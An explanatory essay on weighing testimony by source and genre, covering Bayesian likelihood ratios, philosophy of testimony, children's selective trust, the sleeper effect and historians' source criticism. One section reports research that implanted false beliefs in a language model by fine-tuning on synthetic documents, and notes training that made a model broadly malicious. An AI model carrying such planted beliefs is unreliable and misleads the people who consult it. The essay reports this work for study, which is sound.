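# Teaching Language Models to Weigh Testimony by Source and Genre

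## What does it mean to weigh testimony by source and genre?

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting a very large body of writing, and most of what it can state about the world comes from that writing. This includes encyclopedias, forum posts, novels, satire, advertising and propaganda, which do not deserve equal trust. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which displays machine-written summaries above search results, advised eating at least one small rock a day. The advice came almost word for word from a 2021 headline in The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, according to The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion*.

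Weighing testimony means letting a statement change one's estimate of the facts as much as its origin warrants. The idea is much older than computing, and philosophers and statisticians supplied most of its vocabulary.

### Testimony, source, genre and intent

Testimony is a statement that a hearer takes as evidence because someone made it, not because the hearer checked it. Bus timetables and rumours are both testimony.

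Philosophers do not agree on a tighter definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out several. C. A. J. Coady's strict definition requires that the statement be evidence, that the speaker offer it as evidence and be competent to get the matter right, and that the audience need evidence on an open question. Critics reply that someone wildly unreliable about spontaneous human combustion still testifies when telling you that it happens all the time. Elizabeth Fricker puts no limit on the subject or on what the speaker knows about it. Her broad definition is more useful here because it separates whether something is testimony from how much weight it deserves.

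Jennifer Lackey distinguishes between testimony for the speaker and testimony for the hearer. A speaker testifies by reasonably intending to convey some information. A statement is testimony for a hearer who reasonably takes it to convey that information, whatever the speaker meant. The Onion headline is not testimony in either sense, because its writer did not intend to give dietary advice and no reasonable reader would take it as such.

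Source reliability is how often a source's assertions about a given subject are true, and it can vary widely between subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that your friends are probably very reliable about their own taste in music and rather less reliable about politics. A single score for how far to trust a person therefore leaves out most of what a hearer needs.

Genre is the kind of text, and it determines whether the author offers the sentences as true. Intent is what the author wants the text to do, such as inform, amuse, persuade or deceive. The philosopher Searle (1975) shows why both matter in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* by comparing a New York Times report by Eileen Shanahan with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*. Both writers use words literally. Shanahan reports that a group of officials rejected a proposal of President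 Nixon's, which commits her to the report's truth, to believing it, and to being able to produce evidence for it. Murdoch writes that a young lieutenant pottered in a garden outside Dublin in April 1916, but she makes none of these commitments. She pretends to assert it without meaning to deceive anyone, and relies on conventions that suspend the usual rules, whereas a liar breaks those rules.

Searle concluded that the author's intention makes a text fiction, and that no property of the wording marks it as such. This makes fiction hard to identify from the words alone, which are often most of what a language model has. The model must infer the intention from the surroundings, such as the name of the publication or the other articles on the page. García-Carpintero (2022) notes that the view of fiction as pretended assertion once had many defenders and still has some. Philosophers still argue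 over whether that view is right or fiction is a speech act of its own kind, but on either account the novelist is not vouching for the truth of the sentence.

Genre also doesn't settle the status of a whole document. A novel can be decent evidence about a city's street plan even if it is no evidence about the people walking there. Murdoch's Dublin is the real Dublin. Searle points out that Conan Doyle would have made a mistake if he had sent Sherlock Holmes from Baker Street to Paddington Station by an impossible route, but that it wasn't a mistake to write about a Dr Watson who never existed. Searle also considers the sentence about happy families at the start of *Anna Karenina* a genuine assertion by Tolstoy.

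The sentence "Geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day" would be evidence in a geology text, because the writer would hardly have included it unless something of the sort were true. The same sentence in a joke is not evidence, because the writer chose it for its absurdity.

### The updating rule

Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising an estimate in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.20 is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The rule is:

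posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds are the hearer's odds on the claim before and after the report. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The report's weight therefore depends on whether the speaker would have spoken differently had the facts been different, and the formula has no term for how confident the speaker sounds.

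Take a multiple-choice question with four options, and a source that picks the right one with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. Suppose the source names option B. If B is correct, the chance of that report is r. If B is wrong, the source must have erred, which has probability 1 − r, and must have landed on B rather than on either of the other two wrong options, which happens a third of the time. The ratio is therefore r divided by (1 − r)/3, or 3r/(1 − r). Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, used this formula as a benchmark for two small open models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, both of which departed from it. For a hearer who starts by giving option B a probability of 0.20, it yields the following:

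| How often the source is right (r) | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm of the ratio | Probability of B after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | −1.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 27 | 3.30 | 0.87 |

A source that is right a quarter of the time is no better than guessing, so its report should not change the hearer's beliefs. If a source does worse than guessing, its report should make the hearer less confident in whatever it claims. The third column is included because researchers often work with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which turn multiplication into addition. A source with a ratio of 27 adds 3.3 to a claim's log-odds, whatever the claim's initial odds.

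How likely a claim seemed beforehand still matters, so a reader can doubt an unlikely claim even when it comes from a good source. A reader who gives the rock advice one chance in a million of being right, and then hears it from a source with a ratio of 27, should end at about 27 in a million.

The figure of 27 also depends on the errors being random, but people who get a question wrong often choose the same tempting answer. If all the errors of a 90% source land on option B whenever B is wrong, the ratio for a report of B falls to 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the hearer's probability reaches only about 0.69.

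A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the ratio is r/(1 − r). A source that is right half the time therefore provides no evidence, although its ratio on the four-option question was three. So a reliability figure means little unless we know how many answers the source could choose from.

The weight of testimony is also limited by the quality of the source's own evidence. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a simulated reporter draws a coloured chip from one of two urns and announces the colour, and a language model must judge which urn it was. If the reporter is truthful with probability r, the announcement should shift the odds between the urns by a factor of at most r/(1 − r), which is 4 at 80% truthfulness. It reaches that maximum only if the colour settles which urn the chip came from. If 70% of the chips in the first urn are red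 and 30% in the second, the same reporter will announce "red" with probability 0.62 when drawing from the first urn and 0.38 when drawing from the second, so the announcement should shift the odds by a factor of only about 1.6.

### Genre in the formula

Genre affects the same ratio. Murdoch may have known a great deal about Dublin in 1916, but she was equally likely to write of this lieutenant in his garden whether or not such a man existed. The ratio is therefore about 1, and would be even if she had been the city's leading historian. Expertise raises the ratio only when what an author writes depends on the facts. For satire the ratio may be slightly under 1, because a satirist would be less likely to joke that geologists recommend eating rocks if they really did.

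A mattress maker who advertises a mattress as comfortable is asserting it in Searle's full sense, but would do so whether or not it was true, so the praise is almost no evidence of comfort. The advertised price is much stronger evidence of what the mattress costs, because customers soon complain when a shop misstates its prices. Liars who know the answer and steer people away from it have a ratio below 1, so a reader who knows they are lying can learn from their claims by becoming less confident in them.

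Readers are often unsure of a text's genre, and this doubt can make the text much weaker evidence. Suppose a text answers the four-option question, and it is equally likely to be a sincere report from a 90% source or a joke whose author picked an option without regard to the truth. The text is right 57.5% of the time, the average of 90% and 25%, and its likelihood ratio is about 4, compared with 27 for a report known to be sincere. A reader who gave the answer a probability of 0.20 beforehand ends near 0.50 instead of 0.87. Improving the sincere author's accuracy to 99% would raise the ratio only to about 5. In a case like this, learning the text's genre helps far more than finding a better expert.

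### Why copies do not add up

Several people reporting the same thing are more convincing than one, provided that their errors are independent. If three such sources, each right 70% of the time, give the same answer to a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds, each report multiplies the odds in favor of that answer by 7/3. Together they multiply the odds by about 12.7, which gives a probability of 0.93. But if the second and third sources merely copied the first, their reports add no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.70.

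In general, a second report multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the probability that its author would repeat the first report if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would repeat it if the claim were false. For someone who republishes everything, that factor is 1, so their report leaves the odds unchanged. According to *AI Overviews*, Google's post about the episode, The Onion's rock joke had also appeared on the website of a geological software company. A reader who counted that page as a second opinion would have counted The Onion twice.

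Some copied reports carry information. If an editor passes on 90% of the true stories that come in and 40% of the false ones, the editor's decision to pass on a story multiplies the odds that it is true by 2.25, enough to raise the probability from 0.70 to 0.84. The philosopher Alvin Goldman had warned novices against judging a dispute by the number of experts on each side. David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* (2006) that the warning was often sound but rested on a "non-independence principle" that is not true in general. The arithmetic supports both of them. Simply counting experts is a mistake, but an expert who has read another's work still adds evidence if they would have caught an error in it.

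### How models learn and how they use documents

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (billions, in a large model) that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable in the same context. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its parameters alone, without a document in its input.

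Fine-tuning is further training of the same model on a smaller set of texts or tasks, such as sample conversations or problems with a reward for correct answers. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Olmo 3, another open model family, used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and 45 billion, less than one per cent as many, for post-training, the fine-tuning that comes at the end.

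A trained model works from a context, which contains the user's question and any other text the system supplies. In retrieval, the system searches the web or another collection for relevant documents and adds them to the context before the model writes its answer. Google's AI Overviews uses retrieval, and Google explained that the feature draws on the company's search rankings and does not simply generate an answer from training data. Processing retrieved documents does not change the model's parameters.

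### Two occasions for weighing

A model can therefore give a satirical article too much weight on two quite separate occasions.

Training on an article changes the model's parameters. In its plain form, the training objective treats all tokens alike, so a word from The Onion counts as much as a word from a geology textbook, and the model isn't required to record where a claim came from. Researchers say a model internalises a text when it treats the content as true in answering later questions. If a model internalises textbooks more than jokes, the cause must be either something it has learned about the two kinds of writing or something the developers did to the data.

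At reading time, the model still has the document, along with its headline, its publisher and anything the user has added about it. The model can compare the document with other documents and with its parametric knowledge, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The rock advice was a failure at this stage, because the search system found the joke and the model passed it on.

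Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared the two routes using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model well behind the best of late 2026. They tested 24 false claims, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (it is actually 350°F). In one condition, they put the claim in the model's instructions, using the most effective of twenty prompts that another model wrote to be as convincing as possible. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

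Both prompting and fine-tuning got the model to use the false claim in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But the prompted model often gave up the claim when the researchers told it to answer from common sense and first principles, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Under the same challenges, the fine-tuned model mostly maintained the claim and sometimes argued back. Even so, a model fine-tuned to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law would use the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

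A finding about how models handle documents in context cannot substitute for a finding about training, or the reverse. The experiment does not show how training weighs one source against another, because its synthetic documents, which included academic papers, news articles and textbooks, all agreed.

### Predicting a text without believing it

A language model can learn to predict falsehoods without believing them. After the words "Geologists recommend eating at least one small", the right prediction is "rock" if the text comes from The Onion, and a model that makes this prediction has learned something true about The Onion. Similarly, predicting posts on a flat-earth forum well requires predicting flat-earth arguments. To predict text well across the whole web, a model must learn what each kind of author tends to write.

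This is close to what the updating rule requires. A likelihood ratio compares two predictions: how probable this report would be from this source if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. Training on prediction rewards a model for learning such regularities, but it does not directly reward inferring what is true from what authors write. A model could predict satirists very well and still answer a sincere question about how many rocks to eat with the continuation it saw most often in training.

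Experiments suggest that what a model says can differ from what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B speak as historical characters, including Darwin. For each character, they fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in that character's voice. They then applied a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to score statements on a scale where 0 is typical of falsehoods and 1 of truths. The fine-tuned Llama gave the character's identity as its own 98% of the time. But the scores of falsehoods that the character would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, rose by only 0.05. When the researchers wrote one of these claims into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether it was sure, it stood by the claim in 14% of cases.

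Two other kinds of training had larger effects. Training the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in the character's voice raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the period beliefs 62% of the time when challenged. Fine-tuning that makes a model broadly malicious raised the score of falsehoods about historical evils by 0.28. So a model can learn to voice a view without internalising it, but whether it does depends on the form of the training. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as a shorthand, and they concede that this kind of probe may be detecting how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true. The challenge test does not depend on the probe, and the simple role-play training also had far less effect there than the other two.

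## How do people decide whom to believe?

People rely on others for most of what they know, and those others sometimes gain by misleading them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that communication remains worth the risk only because hearers can filter what they hear. Hearers do this through what the paper calls epistemic vigilance, which involves assessing the speaker's competence and motives as well as the content of the message.

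### Checking the speaker and the message

A reliable informant must have the right information and intend to share it. Sperber and colleagues call these two conditions competence and benevolence, and both depend on the topic, the audience and the occasion. In their example, you can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Her praise is then weak evidence, like the mattress maker's, because she has an interest in making the sale.

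Adjusting trust this finely takes effort, and people often fall back on a general impression. In an experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, Willis and Todorov asked people to rate the trustworthiness of faces in photographs, shown either for a tenth of a second or with no time limit. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.73, so a longer look didn't change the impression much. Consistent impressions can still be inaccurate. Even with training, people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, including lies told by three-year-olds.

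Hearers also compare the message with what they already believe. On this account, they use only the few beliefs that came to mind in understanding the sentence, because searching all of memory would take too long. If a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant around the corner, you reject the claim. If you took Gil to be in his early twenties and he tells you he is 29, you correct your estimate. It is harder when Lucy, whom you also trust, says that Gil must be in his early thirties, because you then have to lower your confidence in your own estimate or in Lucy. A hearer who followed the updating rule and was unsure of Lucy's reliability would usually lower both a little, because an implausible claim is also evidence about the person who makes it.

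A speaker can still offer an argument when the hearer doesn't quite trust her. Suppose Barbara thinks that Steve has a new girlfriend, but expects Andy to doubt it. She mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot, which Andy will accept, and lets him draw the conclusion. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that human reasoning exists mainly for such exchanges, in which speakers persuade wary hearers and hearers judge arguments without relying on the speaker's word.

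### Does trust need a reason?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a hearer needs positive grounds for believing a speaker. David Hume thought so, and argued that we trust witnesses because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. John Locke was harsher, and wrote that holding other people's opinions makes us "not one jot the more knowing", even when those opinions happen to be true. The view that hearers need positive grounds is now called reductionism, because it holds that testimony yields knowledge only with support from perception and inference. Elizabeth Fricker defends a version that requires grounds to trust the particular speaker.

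Thomas Reid, writing in 1764, believed that God had given people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them, and that they were entitled to rely on both. C. A. J. Coady and other modern defenders of trusting testimony argue instead that words could not have kept their shared meanings unless most of the statements people made with them were true.

Both camps let a hearer reject a claim when there are signs of error or deceit. They disagree about how much to trust a stranger about whom the hearer knows nothing. In terms of the updating rule, they disagree about what reliability to assume before any evidence comes in. The argument from language offers limited help because it supports trust only in ordinary talk on average, and a language could survive even if most of its advertisements were false.

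Sperber and colleagues separate the question of whether people should trust speakers from the factual question of what hearers do. They compare trust in speakers with walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but each also pays a little attention to where the others are going, mostly without noticing it. They can safely trust one another because everyone is watching. So people may be right to accept most of what they hear while still lightly checking all of it.

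### What small children can do

Some of this vigilance appears early. At 16 months, children notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and by age two they often try to correct statements they believe are false.

Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, introduced three- and four-year-olds to two people, one who named familiar objects correctly and one who named them incorrectly. The same two people then named objects the children did not know, so the children could judge the new names only by the speakers' records. Children who could consistently identify the reliable or unreliable speaker preferred the new names from the reliable one.

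Many laboratories have since run versions of this experiment. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) pooled 51 studies of children aged three to six in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*. They found medium-to-large preferences both for more knowledgeable speakers and for speakers with attractive social characteristics. The preference for knowledgeable speakers was stronger at four than at three. Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn from Others*, reviewed 63 papers on word learning, with 6,525 participants, and found that children were selective even in the youngest samples.

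Children take longer to understand lying. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already prefer a kind speaker to a mean one. But children didn't understand that what a known liar tells them is false until they were about four, so a three-year-old can avoid a bad source but cannot yet learn from its lies by believing the opposite.

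In *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence*, Koenig and Jaswal (2011) tested whether children know where an expert's authority stops. They showed 32 three- and four-year-olds videos of two women, and introduced one as an animal doctor who knew more about dogs than anyone. She named pictured dogs by breed ("a Basenji dog"), while the other woman used only descriptions like "a brown dog". The two then gave conflicting made-up names for new dogs or for unfamiliar artifacts. Children who had correctly picked out the expert favored her 64% of the time on dogs, where chance is 50%, and 44% of the time on artifacts, which is not reliably different from chance. These figures are rough because they come from only 12 and 14 children.

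Children generalized more broadly from a speaker's incompetence than from expertise. In a second study, with another 32 children, one woman made errors such as calling a dog "a Sharpei cat", and the other made neutral remarks. The children preferred to rely on the neutral speaker for both dogs and artifacts. This may be sensible, since knowing dog breeds is weak evidence of knowing about tools, but an adult who mistakes a dog for a cat may be unreliable about many things.

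Koenig and Jaswal review earlier work in which children seemed less discerning. Taylor, Esbensen and Bennett told preschoolers about a child who was an "animal expert", and four-year-olds tended to say that this child would also know how a carburetor works, though they said they themselves and ordinary classmates would not. The children in that study had no second informant to compare with the expert. When Lutz and Keil offered a choice between a doctor and a car mechanic, even three-year-olds chose the doctor to explain runny noses and the mechanic to fix a flat tire.

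*(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* (2020) criticizes the two-speaker method. It cites evidence that children as a group side with the accurate speaker, but that an individual child's choices vary with the order of presentation, the child's mood or a wish to be silly. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* (2025) also found an effect of accuracy outside the laboratory, with more at stake. In its field experiments, most five- and six-year-olds refused to leave with a stranger who had given them inaccurate information.

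### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

Descartes held that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea involves accepting it, and that rejection is a second step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, illustrated the difference with a library that contains a few novels. The librarian could put a red tag on fiction and a blue one on nonfiction, or save work by tagging only the fiction. Under the second system, a new, untagged novel looks like nonfiction. If the mind works as Spinoza thought, interrupting people as they process a claim should make them mistake falsehoods for truths, but not truths for falsehoods.

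Gilbert and colleagues tested this on 35 students, who read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor" and believed they were learning Hopi, a Native American language, though the nouns were nonsense. The word "true" or "false" followed most statements, and on some trials a tone sounded less than a second later and the student had to press a button. This interruption barely changed accuracy for true statements (55% without it, 58% with it) but reduced accuracy for false statements from 55% to 35%. When students misidentified statements they had never seen, they more often called them false than true, so a habit of guessing "true" doesn't explain the result. However, each student saw only two interrupted false statements. A second experiment found the same asymmetry even when people learned that an item was false before they saw it.

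In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) used crime reports instead of nonsense words. Participants read reports about a defendant that included statements marked as false, then recommended a prison sentence. Some also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. According to *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* (Yudkowsky, 2007), these distracted participants recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice that when the statements made it look worse. Participants without the extra task recommended averages of 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively.

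Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) gave the main reply in *Believe It or Not: On the Possibility of Suspending Belief*. They pointed out that when you learn that a twyrin is not a doctor, you still don't know what it is, so you can only store the correction as a tag on the original sentence. Other falsehoods are informative. If it is false that someone owns a television, you can picture an unusual, perhaps bookish person, and remember that instead. Hasson and colleagues showed 20 students faces with statements of both kinds. Interruption damaged memory for the uninformative falsehoods, as Gilbert had found, but not for the informative ones.

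A second experiment measured how fast 16 students recognized a word that a statement implied, such as "optimist" after a sentence about someone who expects things to turn out for the best. The students were quicker when they knew the statement was true than when they knew it was false or didn't yet know which it was. If they had believed every statement on reading it, they should have been as quick when they didn't yet know as when they knew it was true.

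Sperber and colleagues add that nobody has a reason to put effort into doubting a claim about an invented noun. They also find trust by default incomplete as an explanation, since a person who becomes critical only when circumstances call for it must be able to notice those circumstances, which is already a form of vigilance. The strong claim that nobody can understand a sentence without believing it therefore looks wrong. A narrower finding still holds: a distracted reader easily loses a correction that offers nothing in place of the false claim. The crime reports also fit this finding, because Gilbert and colleagues deliberately chose false statements that readers could not turn into true ones.

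### When the message outlasts the source

A reader who properly discounts a claim at first may later stop discounting it. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students booklets with four short articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. For each topic, half the students read articles attributed to a source that most of them trusted, and half read the same articles attributed to a source that most did not trust. For the submarine articles, the sources were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students had rated trustworthy, and the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% had. The students answered questionnaires five days before reading, immediately afterwards, and four weeks later, and 61 of them were present all three times.

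| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers right, straight after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Quiz answers right, four weeks later | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| Net opinion change, straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Net opinion change, four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |

The source made no difference to how many facts the students learned, but on the day they read the articles, net opinion change was over three times as large for trusted sources as for distrusted ones. Net opinion change is the share of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position, minus the share in which a student moved away. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect.

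Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students no longer thought of the source spontaneously when the topic came up. The students knew that the submarine article was Pravda's, but did not use that knowledge when giving an opinion about submarines. Forgetting who wrote the articles doesn't quite explain the result, because 55% of those who had disagreed with a distrusted source at the start could still name it when asked four weeks later.

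The rise was small, a net nine cases out of 122. The strong statistical result was the difference between the two kinds of source, which came partly from the trusted ones losing influence. Later researchers found the effect less dependable than its fame suggested. The encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects* describes a 2004 synthesis by Kumkale and Albarracín, who concluded that the effect occurs reliably under certain conditions, for instance when people think hard about the message as they receive it. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that a source's reputation affects opinion less as time passes.

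### Facts from stories

Fiction is a harder test than Pravda, because readers know before they start that the author isn't vouching for the sentences. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories containing correct and incorrect claims about the real world, then answer general knowledge questions. The readers used both kinds of claims in their answers, and did so more after reading a story repeatedly. They were aware of relying on the stories, but reading a story also made them more likely to believe they had known the "fact" before the experiment, even when it was an error that people rarely made without reading the story.

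Learning from novels is reasonable, since most of the incidental geography in them is right. But readers find it hard to stop when they have reason to. In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) warned students that the stories contained errors, but the warning did not reduce their reliance on the stories. Simpler stories, which should have left more attention free for checking, didn't help either. Making readers check each sentence for errors as they read did help. Even then, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the work, readers repeated 5% of the errors they had spotted.

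Psychologists have often explained such results as failures of source monitoring, the process by which people work out where a memory came from. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that source monitoring alone cannot explain how people keep fiction and fact apart.

### Are people gullible?

Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not gullible. His argument is evolutionary. If hearers believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until they were better off not listening. People still listen to one another constantly, so they must calibrate their trust well enough to benefit on average.

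The philosopher Kourken Michaelian has questioned whether vigilance by hearers explains why most testimony is reliable. People are poor at detecting lies, which gives his doubt some support, and testimony may be reliable simply because most speakers are honest. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replies that speakers are honest largely because others check what they say, remember it and hold lies against them. If so, hearers don't need to be good at reading faces, provided that lies are discovered often enough to damage a reputation. That protection would be much weaker with an anonymous source or one the hearer will never meet again.

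Defenders of vigilance can also say that the laboratory failures mostly involve things that didn't matter to the participants, such as invented nouns and stray details in a story. This is a reasonable answer to the Hopi experiment, but it is less convincing for Marsh and Fazio's students, who repeated errors about fairly well-known facts despite an explicit warning. Even when people do care, they don't always judge expertise well. Mimi Ko Cruz of the University of California, Irvine describes research from 2026 in which people rated the credentials of experts they preferred as more relevant and more extensive than the biographical facts warranted. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes groups that make dissenters unwelcome, and suggests that their members have given up their usual vigilance for something close to recklessness.

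Much of this evidence is compatible with Mercier's view because it concerns a different stage. Vigilance works while a person is taking in a message, and people are fairly selective at that stage. Preschoolers prefer accurate speakers, and Yale students largely discounted Pravda on the day they read it. The sleeper effect and the story experiments concern what happens later, when people recall the claim. They have often stored it without its source, or they fail to consult the source they stored. To match people, a language model would have to discount a bad source when reading it. It would do better than most people if it also kept the source attached to the claim and used it every time the claim came up.

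## How do historians judge a source?

Most of the witnesses historians rely on are dead and can't be questioned, so historians have worked out rules, called source criticism, for testing what those witnesses left behind. In their classic French manual, *Introduction to the Study of History*, Langlois and Seignobos (1898) presented these rules as a defence against a natural habit of trust. One of their examples is Michel Chasles, a distinguished mathematician who accepted as genuine the letters that Vrain-Lucas had forged and signed as Cleopatra, Vercingetorix and Mary Magdalene.

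### The six steps

Historians divide the work in different ways, but it comes down to six steps:

1. Provenance and authenticity: who produced the document, when and where, and is it what it appears to be?
2. Genre and purpose: what kind of text is it, and what did the author want it to do?
3. Position to know: could the author have observed the facts, or learned them from someone who had?
4. Interest: what did the author, or the author's group, stand to gain if readers believed it?
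5. Independence: did the witnesses reach the claim separately, or did some copy others?
6. Corroboration: does the claim agree with independent witnesses and with other kinds of evidence?

Historians can take steps 1 and 2 once for a whole document, but they have to repeat steps 3 and 4 for each statement, because a writer who is honest and well placed to know about one matter may be neither on the next. Langlois and Seignobos therefore wanted historians to break a document into separate statements and label each one as worthless, suspect, probably true or of unknown value. They recommended sorting the statements on slips of paper. A historian who works from labelled slips sees the verdict on the source whenever the claim comes up, whereas Hovland and Weiss's students had to remember who wrote the articles.

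### Provenance and the Donation of Constantine

An author's name on a document is only presumptive evidence of who wrote it, usually strong for modern documents and often very weak for ancient ones. Historians check the name against the document's own features. Saint Bonaventure was born in 1221, so a poem in eleventh-century handwriting cannot be his. A genuine charter from the Merovingian kings, who ruled the early medieval Franks, should contain the set phrases found in other Merovingian charters. Historians also use the events a document mentions to date it. The author probably wrote after the latest of these events and before the next one they would have mentioned if it had already happened.

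The most famous forgery exposed in this way is the Donation of Constantine. In this decree, the fourth-century Roman emperor Constantine appears to give Pope Sylvester I authority over Rome and the western empire. Medieval popes cited it to support their political claims. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that it was a forgery, largely from its language. The decree mentions "satraps" among the leading men of Rome, but satraps were Persian governors. It also lists Constantinople among the chief seats of the Church, though Constantine had not yet founded the city at the decree's supposed date. Historians now usually date the forgery to the eighth century.

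Valla's reasoning fits the updating rule. A secretary of Constantine's would hardly ever have mentioned satraps in a Roman decree, but a writer four centuries later, who had only a vague idea of Roman government, might well have done so. The word "satraps" is therefore much more probable if the decree is a forgery than if it is genuine. Valla was not neutral, since he worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was in conflict with the pope over Naples. His partiality matters less than a witness's would, because anyone with good Latin could check his argument.

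Scholars can also be too suspicious. Père Hardouin attributed the works of Virgil and Horace to medieval monks, and Langlois and Seignobos thought him just as ridiculous as Chasles.

### Purpose, knowledge and interest

A genuine document can still mislead a reader who mistakes its genre. Some medieval churchmen, when elected to high office, first declared themselves unworthy and refused it. People long took this for humility, until they compared it with other cases and saw that it was a convention. A signature on an official report shows that the signer agreed to it, but not that they attended the meeting it describes. Literary writers may embellish, so Langlois and Seignobos advised historians to be more suspicious of a statement the more artistically interesting it was. This is a useful check on a reader's taste, but it is too strong as a general rule because dramatic things do happen.

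Whether an author was in a position to know something depends on place, attention and time. A minor official is a poor source on a council's secret discussions, and a soldier in the middle of a battle is too busy to observe it carefully. Above all, the historian should ask when the author wrote the observation down. Langlois and Seignobos particularly distrusted memoirs because people often write them at the end of their careers.

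Even good witnesses get much of their information from others. A general describing his own battle relies largely on his officers, so the historian must ask what the officers could see. If they heard it from someone else, the historian tries to trace the account back to the first observer, but usually can't. Old collections of Arab traditions are unusual in listing the people who passed each one on.

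This step rules out a statement as evidence of a fact if its author could have had no information about that fact. In the updating rule, such a statement has a likelihood ratio of 1. Every other judgement about a single statement is a matter of probability.

To judge an author's interest, the historian has to ask what the author hoped to gain, which may differ from what a modern reader would want. Admissions that damage the speaker usually deserve extra trust, because people seldom lie to their own disadvantage. But Langlois and Seignobos cite Charles IX of France, who falsely boasted of organising the 1572 St Bartholomew's Day massacre of Protestants. A reader who mistook this boast for a confession would wrongly give it extra trust. People also lie for a party or a church, even when they gain nothing themselves.

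### Three chronicles and one lost original

Suppose three medieval chronicles report that a fire destroyed an abbey and killed forty monks. They give the same details in the same order, and all three name as abbot a man who had died ten years before the fire. A historian would suspect that the chronicles copied from one another or from a common source, and so would not count them as three separate witnesses. Independent observers rarely describe a complicated event in the same way, and they are even less likely to make the same odd mistake. Langlois and Seignobos compare the historian to an examiner who catches two neighbouring candidates copying because they made the same errors.

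The historian then works out how the three are related. Everything in D is also in C, and D repeats a mistake otherwise found only in C, so D is probably a copy of C and adds no independent evidence. B and C each include details that the other leaves out, so neither can be the other's only source. Both probably drew on an earlier account, now lost, which historians might call X. Whatever B and C share probably came from X, so the historian can reconstruct part of X from them. A detail that appears only in B, such as the abbot's dying words, could come from X or be an invention of B's author.

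If B and C used X separately, their agreement is good evidence of what X said, but no further evidence that X was right. There is still only one witness to the fire, and the historian must judge X by the first four steps as far as the fragments allow.

Medieval writers copied one another freely. Some passages by Einhard, a ninth-century chronicler, come from the Roman biographer Suetonius and have nothing to do with the ninth century. Langlois and Seignobos therefore refused to treat agreement between accounts as conclusive until the historian had shown that the accounts were independent. They also thought two accounts prove more when they agree on only a few points, because accounts that match throughout probably share a source.

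### Corroboration

When witnesses contradict each other, Langlois and Seignobos reject both compromise and majority rule. They point out that if one person says that two and two make four and another says five, the answer is not four and a half. They also argue that several suspect statements should not outweigh a single statement that is free of suspicion.

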